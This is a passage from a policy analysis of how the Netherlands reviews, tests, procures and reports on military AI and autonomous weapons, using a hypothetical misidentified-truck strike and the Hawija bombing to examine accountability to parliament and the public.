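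He does see a use for explanations in design and in finding the cause of errors. Schraagen (2024) likewise sees explanations as mainly for developers and certification authorities, but adds that users may need them in some cases. This work appears in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, a volume that the Dutch defence ministry funded.

The Delft philosopher Scott Robbins argues, more radically, that an explanation is useful only if people already know which considerations are acceptable, in which case they could program those considerations directly and would not need modern AI. This does not hold for the classifier, because an officer can see that a load of pipes is a bad reason to call a truck a launcher without being able to write a program that recognises launchers from every angle.

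*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues that we need to know why people acted to decide how culpable they are, but that when an opaque system fails, it may be unclear whether the cause was the design, the training data or misuse. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that commanders who cannot explain an AI system's conclusion may be unable to meet their own standards of justification. That goes too far if explaining the conclusion means explaining the network's internal workings. Doctors can justify prescribing a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown how well it works and for whom.

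Wood's argument is stronger for the ten seconds before the strike, and the studies of saliency maps mostly support it. Reliability also helps the people in the truck more, since a classifier that rarely mistakes trucks for launchers might have saved them. After the strike, however, an error rate cannot show whether the classifier failed because of unusual dust that nobody could have foreseen or because the supplier had trained it on too few trucks. Investigators who have the image and the software can test both possibilities by digitally removing the dust or the pipes, running the classifier again and seeing whether the label changes.

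The relatives need to know why the unit searched a road with civilian traffic and why the commander accepted the expected number of false alarms. Even a perfect account of how the network mistook pipes for a missile tube would not explain those decisions. Only people can give those reasons, which others can check against the orders and test reports.

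## Weapon reviews and the duties of suppliers

An investigator of the truck strike can read test reports only if someone demanded them before the unit received the munition. States have a reason to demand them under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". In this weapon review, the people who want a weapon must justify it while the state can still change or refuse it.

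Few autonomous weapons would be unlawful in all circumstances. The munition in the truck case might be lawful over an empty plain but unlawful over a busy road. A reviewer who answers only yes or no therefore doesn't tell the commander where and for how long the unit may use the weapon, which is what the commander most needs to know.

Article 36 does not specify who carries out the review, how thorough it must be, or whether anyone else may read it. It also binds only states, so a company can work on a classifier for years without a lawyer reviewing it, and then find that no army can lawfully use the product.

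### The committee and the minister

In a 2021 reply to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet confirmed that all weapon systems, including autonomous ones, must meet the requirements of international law. The AIRCW, a committee that dates from 1978, checks compliance for the Netherlands. Minister Hennis-Plasschaert gave it its present form in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik* (2014). The Commander of the Armed Forces chairs the committee, and the ministry's director of legal affairs is deputy chair. The other members are the heads of policy, procurement and military healthcare. A working group of officials and representatives of the armed services supports the committee, and both bodies can invite outside experts.

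The ministry has to consult the working group twice about a new weapon:

1. when it starts to define what it needs;
2. when it chooses a specific product, before it asks producers for quotes or makes any commitment.

The ministry chose these moments partly to avoid claims for damages if it had to change or cancel a project late. The early timing is a drawback for software, because much of the test evidence is likely to come from the manufacturer at that stage. But according to the decree's explanatory note, buyers should take the committee's role into account when they write tender requirements. They could require every bidder to hand over error rates and a copy of the software for testing.

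The committee adopts its advice unanimously, and the minister then decides whether the armed forces may use the weapon. The director of legal affairs can therefore block an approval and the head of procurement can block a rejection, but the decree contains no procedure for a deadlock. All the permanent members work for the organisation that wants the weapon. The explanatory note's justification is that senior managers can make sure the organisation follows the advice. That is an advantage over an outside panel that the ministry could ignore, but the lack of outsiders on the committee makes publication more important.

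Two practices described in the note limit what the committee reviews. For weapons already in use, the committee works from a baseline of 1 January 2000. If this means it accepts whatever was in service by then, it never had to review the Goalkeeper, one of the navy's most autonomous weapons. The note also acknowledges that the committee should formally review every new tactic or doctrine, but in practice this does not happen. A separate board adopts doctrine, and commanders' legal advisers assess one-off methods, often in a hurry. If a unit cut the operator's time to veto from ten seconds to three, it would be using an old weapon in a new way, and the committee might never hear of it.

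The minister can change or withdraw this decree without parliament, as Hennis-Plasschaert did with the previous one. In June 2022, the government promised to explore whether a new law could provide a legal basis for the AIRCW. No such law appears to have followed, so in December 2026 the committee still seems to be based on the 2014 decree. Parliament could use a law to require publication and a new review after major changes, though a law would not automatically make the reviews better.

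### Opinions on shells and rockets

In *Advies ter zake gebruik van* (2022), for example, the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik assesses Excalibur, an artillery shell that steers itself by satellite and inertial navigation. At maximum range, half of all ordinary shells land within about 260 metres of the aim point, compared with 5 to 20 metres for Excalibur. The explosion is much the same, so the working group treats precision as the only relevant difference. It concludes that the shell makes it easier to comply with the laws of war, and allows its use subject to further checks on matters such as working conditions and the environment.

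This reasoning works for a shell that flies to a point someone has chosen, but not for the munition in the truck case, which hit the truck very precisely. Reviewers could still use the opinion's headings for such a weapon if they filled them in differently.

| Heading | Excalibur | Munition in the truck case |
|---|---|---|
| How it works | Satellite and inertial navigation, with steering fins | Classifier version, sensors, and what happens if the operator does not respond |
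| Legal assessment | Greater precision lowers the risk to civilians | How often it mistakes civilian vehicles for launchers, and how many mistakes operators catch |
| Operational limits | None | Largest area, longest search and most traffic allowed |
| Comparison with alternatives | Ordinary shells and other guided ones | A drone whose operator selects each target |
| Conclusion | Allowed on conditions | Allowed only for the tested version and conditions, or not at all |

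The working group deliberately reviewed the shell separately from the howitzer that fires it. If it reviewed the munition separately too, it would leave out the ground station, where the operator sees the image and has to decide.

In a section of the opinion on media and political aspects, the working group also notes that Dutch howitzer fire in the battle of Chora had attracted attention from the press and in court, and calls the new shell a positive development in that light. Such considerations may not belong in a legal review. The timing is also odd. The working group describes the shell as already in use and lists the Netherlands among its users, so this opinion, at least, seems to have come after the forces adopted the weapon.

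Other published opinions also cover conventional weapons. One, on the government's website, covers 20 and 35 millimetre ammunition for use against people, vehicles, ships and aircraft (Rijksoverheid, 2022). Another covers a kit that adds laser guidance to existing rockets (AIRCW, 2022). A third, by the Werkgroep Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik, covers the FN-303, a launcher for less-lethal projectiles. None of these weapons selects its own targets. If the committee has reviewed a weapon that does, its opinion does not appear to be public.

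### The dispute over disclosure

AIV and CAVV advised the government in 2021 to urge other states to put weapon reviews into national law, and suggested that such laws could also require publication. They also wanted a stronger AIRCW that would coordinate talks between the government, companies and scientific institutions.

The government accepted only part of this. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) wrote in *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives* that the Netherlands encourages states to review weapons transparently and to share results where possible, but that mandatory full disclosure was "not advisable" because of state security and commercial confidentiality. They also wanted to avoid unnecessary obstacles for countries still setting up a review procedure. They refused to give the AIRCW the coordinating role because they thought doing so would obscure its main task of legal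 review.

The security argument is sound for some of a review's contents, such as the confidence threshold for an attack. The argument about obstacles is reasonable for a country that might otherwise carry out no reviews, but it does not apply to the Netherlands, which has had a review procedure since 1978.

Hoekstra and Ollongren added that the AIRCW already publishes its advice online, subject to commercial confidentiality and operational considerations. Yet even the Excalibur opinion, which states that it contains no classified or commercially confidential information, could be published only after the minister agreed. The minister who decides whether to approve a weapon therefore also decides whether the public can read the advice on it.

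The ministry could publish a list of the systems reviewed, with the date and outcome of each review, without revealing any thresholds. The list would show whether the committee had reviewed the munition in the truck case, which is the first thing the relatives' lawyer would ask.

### When an update needs a new review

Unlike an ordinary shell, which only ages after its review, a classifier can change every time the supplier retrains it on new images, and nobody can tell from the outside. An update that improves average performance can also make the weapon more dangerous for particular people.

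Suppose an area contains 900 cars and 90 trucks, none of which are launchers. The reviewed version of the classifier wrongly flags 2% of each as launchers. The supplier then releases an update that makes far fewer errors on cars but more on trucks.

| | Reviewed version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Cars wrongly flagged | 18 (2%) | 4.5 (0.5%) |
| Trucks wrongly flagged | 1.8 (2%) | 10.8 (12%) |
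| All false alarms | 19.8 (2%) | 15.3 (1.5%) |

The supplier could honestly advertise fewer false alarms, even though the danger to truck drivers has increased sixfold. The commander would not learn this from a review of the first version.

The problem will become more common as the ministry buys drones that companies keep developing during the contract. The AIRCW's second consultation takes place when the ministry chooses a specific product, and the version that the committee assessed may no longer exist two years later.

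In November 2026, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, published *Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026), which calls for continuous legal review of materially modified systems. The difficulty is deciding which modifications are material. If every security patch counted, a committee chaired by the country's highest-ranking officer would spend nearly all its time reviewing patches. Letting the supplier decide would give it an interest in calling most changes minor.

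For a weapon like the munition in the truck case, the following changes seem serious enough to require a new review:

- The supplier retrains or replaces the classifier, and its error rate for any type of civilian object gets worse.
- The army wants to attack a new type of target, or to use the weapon in terrain or weather outside the tests.
- The operator gets less time, or loses the veto.
- The weapon can search a larger area or for longer.
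- The weapon starts to receive targets from another system, such as an ally's drone.
- Reports from the field show more errors than the reviewers had assumed.

Only the first item requires testing after every update, and software can do most of that work. The original opinion would set a maximum error rate for each type of object. Engineers would run each new version on the same images, and the lawyers would review it only if an error rate exceeded its maximum. The old version would stay in use until the new one was cleared. These tests would allow quick updates but would not detect a danger that nobody had thought to include in the images.

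This arrangement fails if a weapon keeps learning during a mission, because nobody has tested the version that attacks. Ten identical munitions could each behave differently within hours. The simplest solution is to forbid learning in the field, store what the weapons record, and retrain the classifier afterwards. The army would lose some ability to adapt within a battle, but it would know which software its weapons were running.

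### Testing for the conditions of use

The quality of a weapon review depends on the tests behind it. According to Defense and Munitions, a non-binding declaration on military AI backed by the US State Department calls for both testing and well-defined uses, as NATO's reliability principle does. Testing needs a defined use because a test result holds only for the use the testers had in mind.

The number of tests matters too. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* different trucks, testers can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below *p* when

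n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Error rate to rule out | Different trucks needed, without a single mistake |
|---|---|
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

If a system correctly identifies all twenty trucks in a demonstration, its error rate could still be almost 14%. The trucks also have to differ from one another and be representative of those in the area of operations. Three hundred frames from a film of one truck provide little more evidence than a single image. If the army wants the same assurance for day and night, in summer and winter, it needs roughly 1,200 images.

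Testers should keep the test images away from the supplier. A company that has them can train its classifier on them, and the weapon will then perform better in the test than in the field. The ministry would therefore need its own collection, updated with new images from time to time. This would cost far less than a stock of munitions that the army cannot use.

Reviews should also test how people use a weapon. In an earlier opinion on the laser-guided rockets, the AIRCW noted that the guidance fails if the kit is set up wrongly during loading. The rocket then follows a different path from an ordinary unguided one. For the munition in the truck case, reviewers would have to ask how operators perform with a ten-second veto. Reviewers can also learn from accidents elsewhere. For the FN-303, the working group read a Boston police commission's report on the death of Victoria Snelgrove. A Dutch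 reviewer of a loitering munition could ask allies how often it had hit the wrong object.

### What the Palantir safeguards cover

Software that proposes targets raises the same questions, but it may never come before the AIRCW. The committee's remit covers conventional weapons, munitions and methods of warfare. Choosing targets with the help of an algorithm is arguably a new method, but in practice the committee leaves methods to others. State Secretary Boswijk's letter of 29 June 2026 on AI decision support does not mention a legal review.

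While the ministry works on a European system, Boswijk's three safeguards apply to Palantir's software. They protect data sovereignty, the Netherlands' control over who can read and move its data. This matters because an enemy who obtained the data could learn what Dutch forces know.

None of the safeguards gives the ministry a right to inspect the software itself. Suppose the system proposes a school as an enemy command post because it has confused two buildings. The data could be perfectly safe in a Dutch cloud the whole time. To find the cause, Dutch engineers would need to be able to:

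- see which version was running and which data it used;
- run the case again, with one source removed or corrected;
- test the software on cases with known answers;
- refuse an update until they have tested it.

The ministry may already have some of these powers under its contract, which is not public. The records of where data came from should help with the first item by showing what went into a proposal, but they cannot show why the software ranked one building above another. The rule that keeps Palantir's staff out of operations and exercises also means that the people who know the software best will not be there to notice if something is wrong, so the ministry needs its own experts.

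The replacement for Palantir's software is still at an early stage. The Dutch Ministry of Defence is working out the technical building blocks, studying European alternatives and estimating the cost. Boswijk has discussed the plan with his German and French counterparts, and officials are also talking to the United Kingdom and Norway about joint development. A special unit will introduce and test the new system, which should allow the ministry to phase out Palantir's software gradually from mid-2028.

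With a European supplier, the ministry can set its requirements before the system exists, although such a supplier also has trade secrets and is not automatically more open than an American one. Boswijk names legal sovereignty, open standards and data sovereignty among the principles of the policy. Open standards make it easier to export data and to change supplier. The right to test and inspect would be a useful addition, and it will be easier to obtain now than after the partner countries have agreed on a design.

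### Software for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Netherlands has also joined the American programme for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), unmanned combat aircraft that fly with crewed fighters. In March 2026, Jagtenberg, a member of parliament for D66, asked what the government would do if the programme's AI did not meet Dutch or European standards, and how it would handle the risks. Boswijk, the state secretary for defence, replied on 7 April, also on behalf of the minister, that the Americans are developing the software in an open architecture (Jagtenberg and Boswijk, 2026, *Vragen van het lid Jagtenberg (D66) aan de Staatssecretaris van Defensie*). The Dutch ministry can still develop software to Dutch or European standards with research institutes and industry.

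An open architecture is a design with agreed connections between its parts, so that one company's navigation software can work with another's target recognition. A customer can replace a part without rebuilding the aircraft, which makes it less dependent on one supplier. But "open" refers only to the connections, so a customer may be free to add its own module and still have no right to look inside the American ones.

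Boswijk therefore left Jagtenberg's question about risk largely unanswered. He did not explain how the ministry would assess the American software's performance, which it must do before it can know whether it needs its own software. He also did not identify the standards he meant, although Jagtenberg had pointed out that rules for military AI were still at an early stage. A Dutch module would need its own review, including tests of how it works with the American parts, because modules that pass their tests separately can still fail together. For instance, one might report a location a second late while the other treats it as current.

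Boswijk supported joining mainly because the Netherlands could gain knowledge by taking part in testing, research and development now. He considered the two large European fighter programmes too early in their development to offer this. Jagtenberg said that one of them had nearly collapsed and that the other was mainly about a crewed aircraft. The ministry is still exploring European options in a project called MOBIUS.

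Early participation also fits Article 36, which applies from the study and development of a weapon onwards, and it would let Dutch reviewers raise objections while the design can still change. They cannot simply adopt an American review, because the United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I and the Netherlands has to judge the aircraft against its own obligations.

### Duties for the companies

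Companies make many of the decisions on which a review depends. ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) gives the example of the threshold at which a system classifies something as a target. An engineer who lowers that threshold slightly may be deciding whether a munition attacks a truck. The post considers what "lawful by design" could mean for military AI, from building legal rules into the software to conducting legal reviews during the design phase. GC REAIM, a global commission on military AI, has a similar idea called "responsibility by design", in which developers integrate ethical and legal compliance from the start.

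International rules do little to compel suppliers. The UN expert group adopted its report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Horan and colleagues found that the report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous functions. Besides continuous review, they propose stronger technical standards and a structured way for industry and independent experts to inform future rules. Standards would help buyers most if they prescribed how to measure an error rate, so that the ministry could compare suppliers. The independent experts are needed to balance industry's input, because companies will favour rules that their products already meet.

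UNIDIR, the UN's institute for disarmament research, wants to address companies directly. Khotcholava (2026), in *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, argues that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it, and that states therefore need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour. UNIDIR is developing one with the UN human rights office, the *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain*. It is to consist of voluntary principles and practical guidelines, and is also meant to clarify for governments what responsible procurement looks like. It is to cover decisions from data and testing to maintenance after delivery, which would include the updates that a one-off review misses.

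Microsoft and Hitachi America are among the contributors, while other contributors have chosen not to appear on the public list. Their absence is awkward for a project meant to promote accountability. Contributing does not commit a company to anything. Voluntary guidelines can still have an effect if buyers insist on them, since a company that wants a Dutch contract has to accept its terms.

The Dutch advisory bodies recommended this route in 2021. AIV and CAVV wanted the ministry to assess suppliers' work on the interaction between people and machines, and on ethical conditions in the system, and to include both in development contracts. They also wrote that the technologies "must be explainable at all times". Taken literally, this could rule out most modern image classifiers. A contract for the munition in the truck case could demand more practical things:

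- The supplier discloses every type of object that its classifier is known to confuse with a launcher.
- It reports error rates for each type of object separately, along with the conditions of the tests.
- It announces every update in advance, and the ministry may refuse it.
- It lets the ministry test the software with images that the supplier has never seen.
- It keeps old versions, so that investigators can run the one that was in use.

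The first of these would have required the engineer who kept quiet about trucks, or at least her employer, to speak up. Because it is so uncertain whether a developer would be criminally liable after a strike, a contractual duty of this kind may do more than criminal law to prevent one. But only the ministry can enforce this duty, and it may not want to when it urgently needs munitions that only one supplier can deliver.

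Sometimes the supplier asks for limits. The American AI company Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans ("Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case", The Next Web, October 2026). The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon struck a replacement deal with OpenAI the same day, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk ("Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld", law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, November 2026).

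A limit set by one company protects civilians only as long as the customer cannot easily switch to another supplier. A Dutch buyer might also share the government's worry about a supplier's influence, whatever it thinks of Anthropic's demands. A supplier that can change a model after delivery could make it safer or less reliable, and an army that cannot inspect the change has to rely on the supplier's account of its effect.

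## What parliament, auditors and the public are told

A contract can give the defence ministry the right to test a supplier's software, but it gives no such right to members of parliament or to the families of people killed in an attack. They depend on what the ministry tells them, and the rules on what it must tell parliament are much stricter than those on what it must tell the public.

### The minister and the Article 100 letter

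Dutch ministers answer to parliament for everything their ministry does, including decisions they never saw. The minister, not the soldier or official who made a mistake, has to defend it in the House of Representatives. Article 68 of the constitution requires ministers to give members of parliament the information they ask for, unless that would conflict with the interest of the State. Under an unwritten rule, a minister who loses the confidence of the House has to resign. After the truck strike, the minister would have to explain the ten seconds, the search area and the choice of munition, and could do so only if the brigade's reports were accurate.

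Article 68 helps members who know what to ask, while Article 100, in force since 2000, requires the government to inform parliament on its own initiative before it deploys the armed forces to maintain or promote the international legal order. If compelling reasons make that impossible, it must inform parliament as soon as it can. The Article 100 letter follows a fixed checklist that includes the mandate, military feasibility, risks, duration and cost. Parliament has no formal right to approve the mission, but governments seek the support of a broad majority before they send soldiers abroad.

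In 2021 the advisory bodies AIV and CAVV proposed that these letters should also cover autonomous weapons. The House would then receive the information while it could still ask for limits. For the munition in the truck case, the letter could state which types of target it may attack, how large an area it may search and for how long, and whether it attacks or holds fire when the operator does not respond. None of this would reveal to an enemy where the unit is or when it will launch.

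The government never clearly accepted or rejected the proposal on Article 100 letters. In their reply of June 2022, Hoekstra and Ollongren went through the ten numbered recommendations in the advice, and the proposal was not one of them. They did accept a principle that supports it, namely that it must be clear throughout the decision-making process where people exercise control and who is responsible for what. An Article 100 letter would be a natural place to report this to parliament.

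### When the Netherlands defends an ally

Article 100 concerns the international legal order. The constitution treats the defence of the Kingdom as a separate task, and the government counts the defence of NATO territory as part of that task. If Dutch troops helped defend Lithuania against a Russian attack, the government would not have to send parliament an Article 100 letter. The ministry is buying most of its unmanned weapons for this kind of war, and the white paper of June 2026 makes readiness for a large war alongside allies the first goal of the armed forces.

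Parliament would still have other sources of information:

- The government needs parliament's prior approval to declare war, unless an actual state of war makes consultation impossible. States hardly ever declare war any more, though, and NATO's mutual defence clause does not require it. Each ally takes the action it considers necessary.
- Members keep their right to information under Article 68, with its exception for the interest of the State.
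- The government can write to the House voluntarily. It has done so about the Dutch troops in Lithuania, who have been part of a NATO battlegroup there since 2017.
- The House must approve the defence budget, and can use the debate to ask what the money buys.

Voluntary letters have worked reasonably well in peacetime. The practice would be hardest to maintain in the first weeks of a war, when the ministry is busy, secrecy matters most and few members of parliament want to look disloyal.

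A government can decline to join a stabilisation mission but can hardly refuse to help an ally under attack, which is a good reason to treat the decision to fight differently in the two situations. That reason does not apply to information about weapons, because the same munition would search the same kind of road, with the same chance of hitting a truck, whichever article of the constitution applied. A simple solution would be to send the House a letter when each autonomous weapon enters service, stating its limits and the outcome of its legal review, so that the House has this information before any war begins.

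### What the House learns by asking

In 2026 the House obtained a good deal of information about unmanned systems and military AI, and nearly always because somebody asked for it:

- On 18 March the investigative programme Argos reported that the Netherlands wanted American unmanned combat aircraft full of AI. The written questions and answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026) cite that report, and the state secretary replied within three weeks.
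- On 2 June members raised AI decision support during the weekly question hour. State Secretary Boswijk promised more information before the summer recess, and the letter about Palantir from the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) followed on 29 June.
- In September the Netherlands Court of Audit gave the House its comments on the draft defence budget for 2027. The House wrote to the minister on 24 September, and the answer, the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Reactie op aandachtspunten van de Algemene Rekenkamer bij de ontwerpbegroting 2027* (2026), arrived eight days later.
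- On the same 24 September, at a meeting about its agenda, the defence committee asked for a letter on the risks of unmanned systems.

The cabinet answered that last request on 15 October, in the Ministerie van Defensie's letter on risks and regulation. The committee's request covered development and purchase as well as use, so it avoids a weakness of the Article 100 letter, which comes only when a mission is about to start, long after the ministry has bought the weapons.

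When members of parliament ask about policy, the minister still answers by describing it. To find out whether the policy works, members need to follow up with questions whose answers can be checked, such as how many weapons that select their own targets the AIRCW has reviewed, how many seconds an operator gets, how many planted errors operators catch in exercises, and who keeps the logs and for how long. The minister could answer most of these in a few lines, and members would learn something even from a refusal.

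Members also have limited time. When two committees met on 28 January 2026 to discuss the ministry's letter on responsible AI, the agenda recorded by the Tweede Kamer also included the defence cyber strategy and the ministry's IT plans. Investment gets more regular attention. The July letter from the Dutch Ministry of Defence (2026) on buying unmanned systems built on an earlier letter about an action plan to secure their production.

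Parliamentary pressure can still have large effects. According to a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Netherlands started its international dialogue on military AI at the request of the House. That led to the first summit on responsible military AI in 2023.

### What the House heard about Hawija

A request for information is of little use if the answer is wrong. This can happen even when people choose the target and fly the aircraft, as it did with the Dutch air strike on Hawija.

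On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed a workshop in which Islamic State made car bombs. The strike set off the explosives stored there, and the blast destroyed much of the surrounding neighbourhood. At least 70 civilians died. Researchers from the peace organisation PAX and Utrecht University, who interviewed survivors, later counted at least 85.

| When | What the ministry told the House |
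|---|---|
| June 2015 | Minister Hennis-Plasschaert wrote that, as far as was known, Dutch air strikes had caused no civilian casualties. |
| April 2018 | Minister Bijleveld-Schouten wrote that Dutch strikes had probably caused civilian casualties in a few cases, but not where or how many. |
| November 2019 | After the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper *NRC* had identified the strike, Bijleveld-Schouten confirmed the Dutch role and admitted that the House had received incorrect information in 2015. |

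The minister's answer of June 2015 was wrong when it was given, because the Americans had already told the ministry that the reports of civilian deaths were credible. The ministry defended its later silence by citing the safety of its pilots and of ongoing operations. That argument has some force for a pilot's name or a flight route, but much less for the place and date of a strike that the town had witnessed and the enemy already knew about.

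The delay also weakened political accountability. Hennis-Plasschaert had resigned in 2017 over another matter, so her successor, Bijleveld-Schouten, had to defend the incorrect answer, and she survived a vote of no confidence. The House could still demand changes, but it could no longer hold the minister who had misinformed it responsible in the usual way.

In the same letter of November 2019, Bijleveld-Schouten disclosed a second case, which resembles the truck strike more closely. In September 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed a house in Mosul that the coalition had mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters. Four members of Basim Razzo's family died. Razzo survived and spent years seeking an explanation from the Americans. He could not question the right government until he learned that the aircraft was Dutch. The ministry then paid him compensation without accepting liability.

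### The findings of the inquiry commission

Bijleveld-Schouten set up an independent commission on Hawija under the former justice minister Winnie Sorgdrager. The commission reported on 27 January 2025 and criticised both the preparation of the strike and what the ministry said about it afterwards.

The Netherlands relied heavily on American intelligence and could check little of it. A Dutch officer at the coalition's headquarters could refuse a target, but had only limited information on which to base that decision. The workshop was close to homes, and displaced people were living in the area. The standard method for estimating civilian harm counted the effects of the bombs but not of explosives going off inside the target. The commission also concluded that the ministry had repeatedly informed the House late, incompletely or incorrectly.

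Weeks later the ministry had to correct itself again, when it found the F-16 footage that it had told the commission was overwritten.

Most of these failures could recur with an autonomous weapon, as a comparison with the truck case shows.

| Hawija | Truck case |
|---|---|
| The Dutch could not check American intelligence. | The unit cannot check a foreign supplier's classifier. |
| The estimate of civilian harm left out the explosives in the workshop. | The test results leave out a type of truck that is common in the region. |
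| A Dutch officer could refuse the target but knew too little about it. | An operator can veto the attack but sees only a small image and a label. |
| The first report gave the civilian harm as "none". | The log records "launcher destroyed". |

The case in the last row may be the most dangerous. If staff count casualties from the munition's own label, the classifier's mistake also keeps the victims out of the statistics. The ministry would then tell parliament in good faith that it had destroyed a launcher and knew of no civilian casualties. Damage assessments therefore need a source other than the weapon, such as satellite images, hospital reports or a phone call from someone in the village.

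We cannot tell from Hawija how often such things would happen with autonomous weapons. It was a planned attack on a building, with days to prepare, and the secondary explosion caused most of the destruction. A munition that hits a single vehicle will usually kill fewer people, but small incidents are easier to overlook, and journalists are less likely to spend years investigating an attack that kills four people than one that kills seventy.

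### Reporting civilian harm since then

In 2016 the monitoring group Airwars ranked the Netherlands among the least transparent members of the coalition because the ministry did not publish the dates or places of its strikes. In 2020 the ministry began a series of talks with Airwars, PAX and other organisations about how it should prevent, investigate and report civilian harm. For Hawija, the ministry funded reconstruction projects worth about 4.4 million euros, but it did not pay individual victims.

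The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Integraal beleid burgerslachtoffers* (2026), a letter of 9 December to the House, brings together the steps the ministry has taken, partly because of the lessons from Hawija. The minister promises to prevent civilian casualties as far as possible, to assess possible incidents carefully and to be transparent about them. She also sets out a policy on compensation.

Having one policy is an improvement because relatives will know before a strike what to expect, and will not depend on their case reaching the newspapers. But the policy's value depends mostly on how the ministry words its first statement after an attack. "We know of no civilian casualties" can mean that investigators visited the site and found none, that nobody has reported any, or that nobody has looked. In June 2015 the House could not tell which of these the minister meant. The ministry could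 prevent this confusion by always stating what it has checked and when it will report again.

An incident report on an autonomous weapon should also state that the weapon selected its own target. Otherwise parliament could read about ten separate mistakes in a year without noticing that the same classifier caused them all.

### How far the general rules on openness reach

The European Union and the Dutch government have introduced several rules to make public algorithms more transparent, but most of these rules do not apply to military use.

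The EU's AI Act, the most extensive of these, requires documentation, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. Article 2(3) excludes AI placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a company. The reason given in recital 24 is that international law is the better framework for regulating AI where armies use lethal force. This argument would be more convincing if international law contained equally detailed duties to document and test.

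The Act exempts only AI systems used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same object-recognition software for use in a munition and to a port authority for counting lorries, the Act covers only the port authority's version. The Dutch defence ministry could still copy the Act's requirements on logs and documentation into its contracts, and suppliers that also have civilian customers would already know how to meet them.

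The Dutch algorithm register, launched in December 2022, is a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. It too makes exceptions for defence and intelligence work. Because the ministry describes its algorithms only in outline, a relative of someone in the truck could not look up the classifier's error rate.

Under the Open Government Act (Woo), which replaced an older freedom-of-information law in May 2022, anyone can ask a ministry for documents. The ministry has four weeks to decide and can take two more. Its grounds for refusal fall into two groups, and the difference matters a great deal for weapons:

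- Absolute grounds require no weighing against the public interest. They include the security of the State and confidential business data, so they could cover both the munition's settings and the supplier's test reports.
- Relative grounds require the ministry to weigh the harm against the public interest. They include relations with other states and with international organisations such as NATO. When documents are more than five years old, the ministry must explain why the harm still weighs more heavily.

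A journalist asking about the truck strike would probably have the best chance of obtaining documents about people's decisions, such as meeting minutes or the timeline of who informed the minister. Much of the technical file would not be released.

### What auditors can see

The law gives the Netherlands Court of Audit access to ministries' records, including confidential ones, that journalists and most members of parliament lack. It chooses its own subjects and publishes its conclusions. For example, it can read a secret test report on a weapon and tell the public whether the ministry tested it properly, without disclosing the results.

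The Court also published an audit framework for algorithms in 2021, with questions about who is responsible for an algorithm, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, and the management of the IT systems around it. It applied this framework to nine government algorithms in 2022, and only three met all the basic requirements. In 2024 it counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% were in the algorithm register.

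These were mostly civilian applications, such as checking benefits and predicting crime, so the figures are not evidence about targeting software. But they show that announcing a rule is not enough, even in ministries where citizens can complain and journalists can ask questions, and an army works with fewer outside checks than those ministries do.

The government has already accepted the principle that would allow such an audit. Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote in 2022 that auditors must be able to test the ministry's algorithms against standards, and that commercial applications must comply with the ministry's frameworks. In an audit of the munition, the Court could check whether the contract required tests on civilian trucks, whether anyone read the results, and whether the ministry kept the logs. The Court could not judge whether the strike was lawful, and it could hardly examine the supplier's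 code unless the contract gave the ministry a right to it.

An audit also takes months and usually covers a whole programme. It is a good way to find out whether the ministry tests updates before accepting them, but it is poorly suited to explaining a single incident to the families affected.

### Public, confidential or later

Socialist Party senators asked the government how it balances necessary confidentiality against parliamentary scrutiny, a question they considered more pressing now that the defence budget is growing so fast. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius and Boswijk replied in *Antwoorden op schriftelijke vragen over de Ontwerpbegroting over het DMF (K)* that the ministry always carefully weighs transparency, democratic scrutiny and security interests. But the ministry does this weighing itself, and it sometimes has an interest in the outcome that is unrelated to security.

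A ministry can inform parliament about secret material without publishing all of it. In December 2025 the Dutch defence minister sent the House the main points of the military intelligence service's annual plan in a public letter, and shared the full plan, a state secret, with the parliamentary committee on the intelligence services (Dutch Ministry of Defence, 2025). The ministry could handle the file on an autonomous weapon in the same way.

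| | Public disclosure | Confidential briefing | Delayed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns it | Everyone, including the enemy | A small group of members | Everyone, after a fixed period |
| What they can do with it | Debate, sue, vote | Question the minister behind closed doors | Correct the record and learn from it |
| Main drawback | May help an enemy deceive the weapon | Members cannot use it in public | The people responsible may have left |
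| Suitable items in the truck case | That the strike took place, the number of deaths, the type of weapon | The confidence threshold, known weaknesses of the classifier | The search area, the orders, edited images |

A member of parliament who learns in a confidential briefing that a Dutch munition killed four civilians cannot tell the relatives. A minister can also use a briefing to silence a critic, who may then have to keep quiet about something she would otherwise have learned from a newspaper. Confidential briefings therefore work best for technical details that are not needed for public debate.

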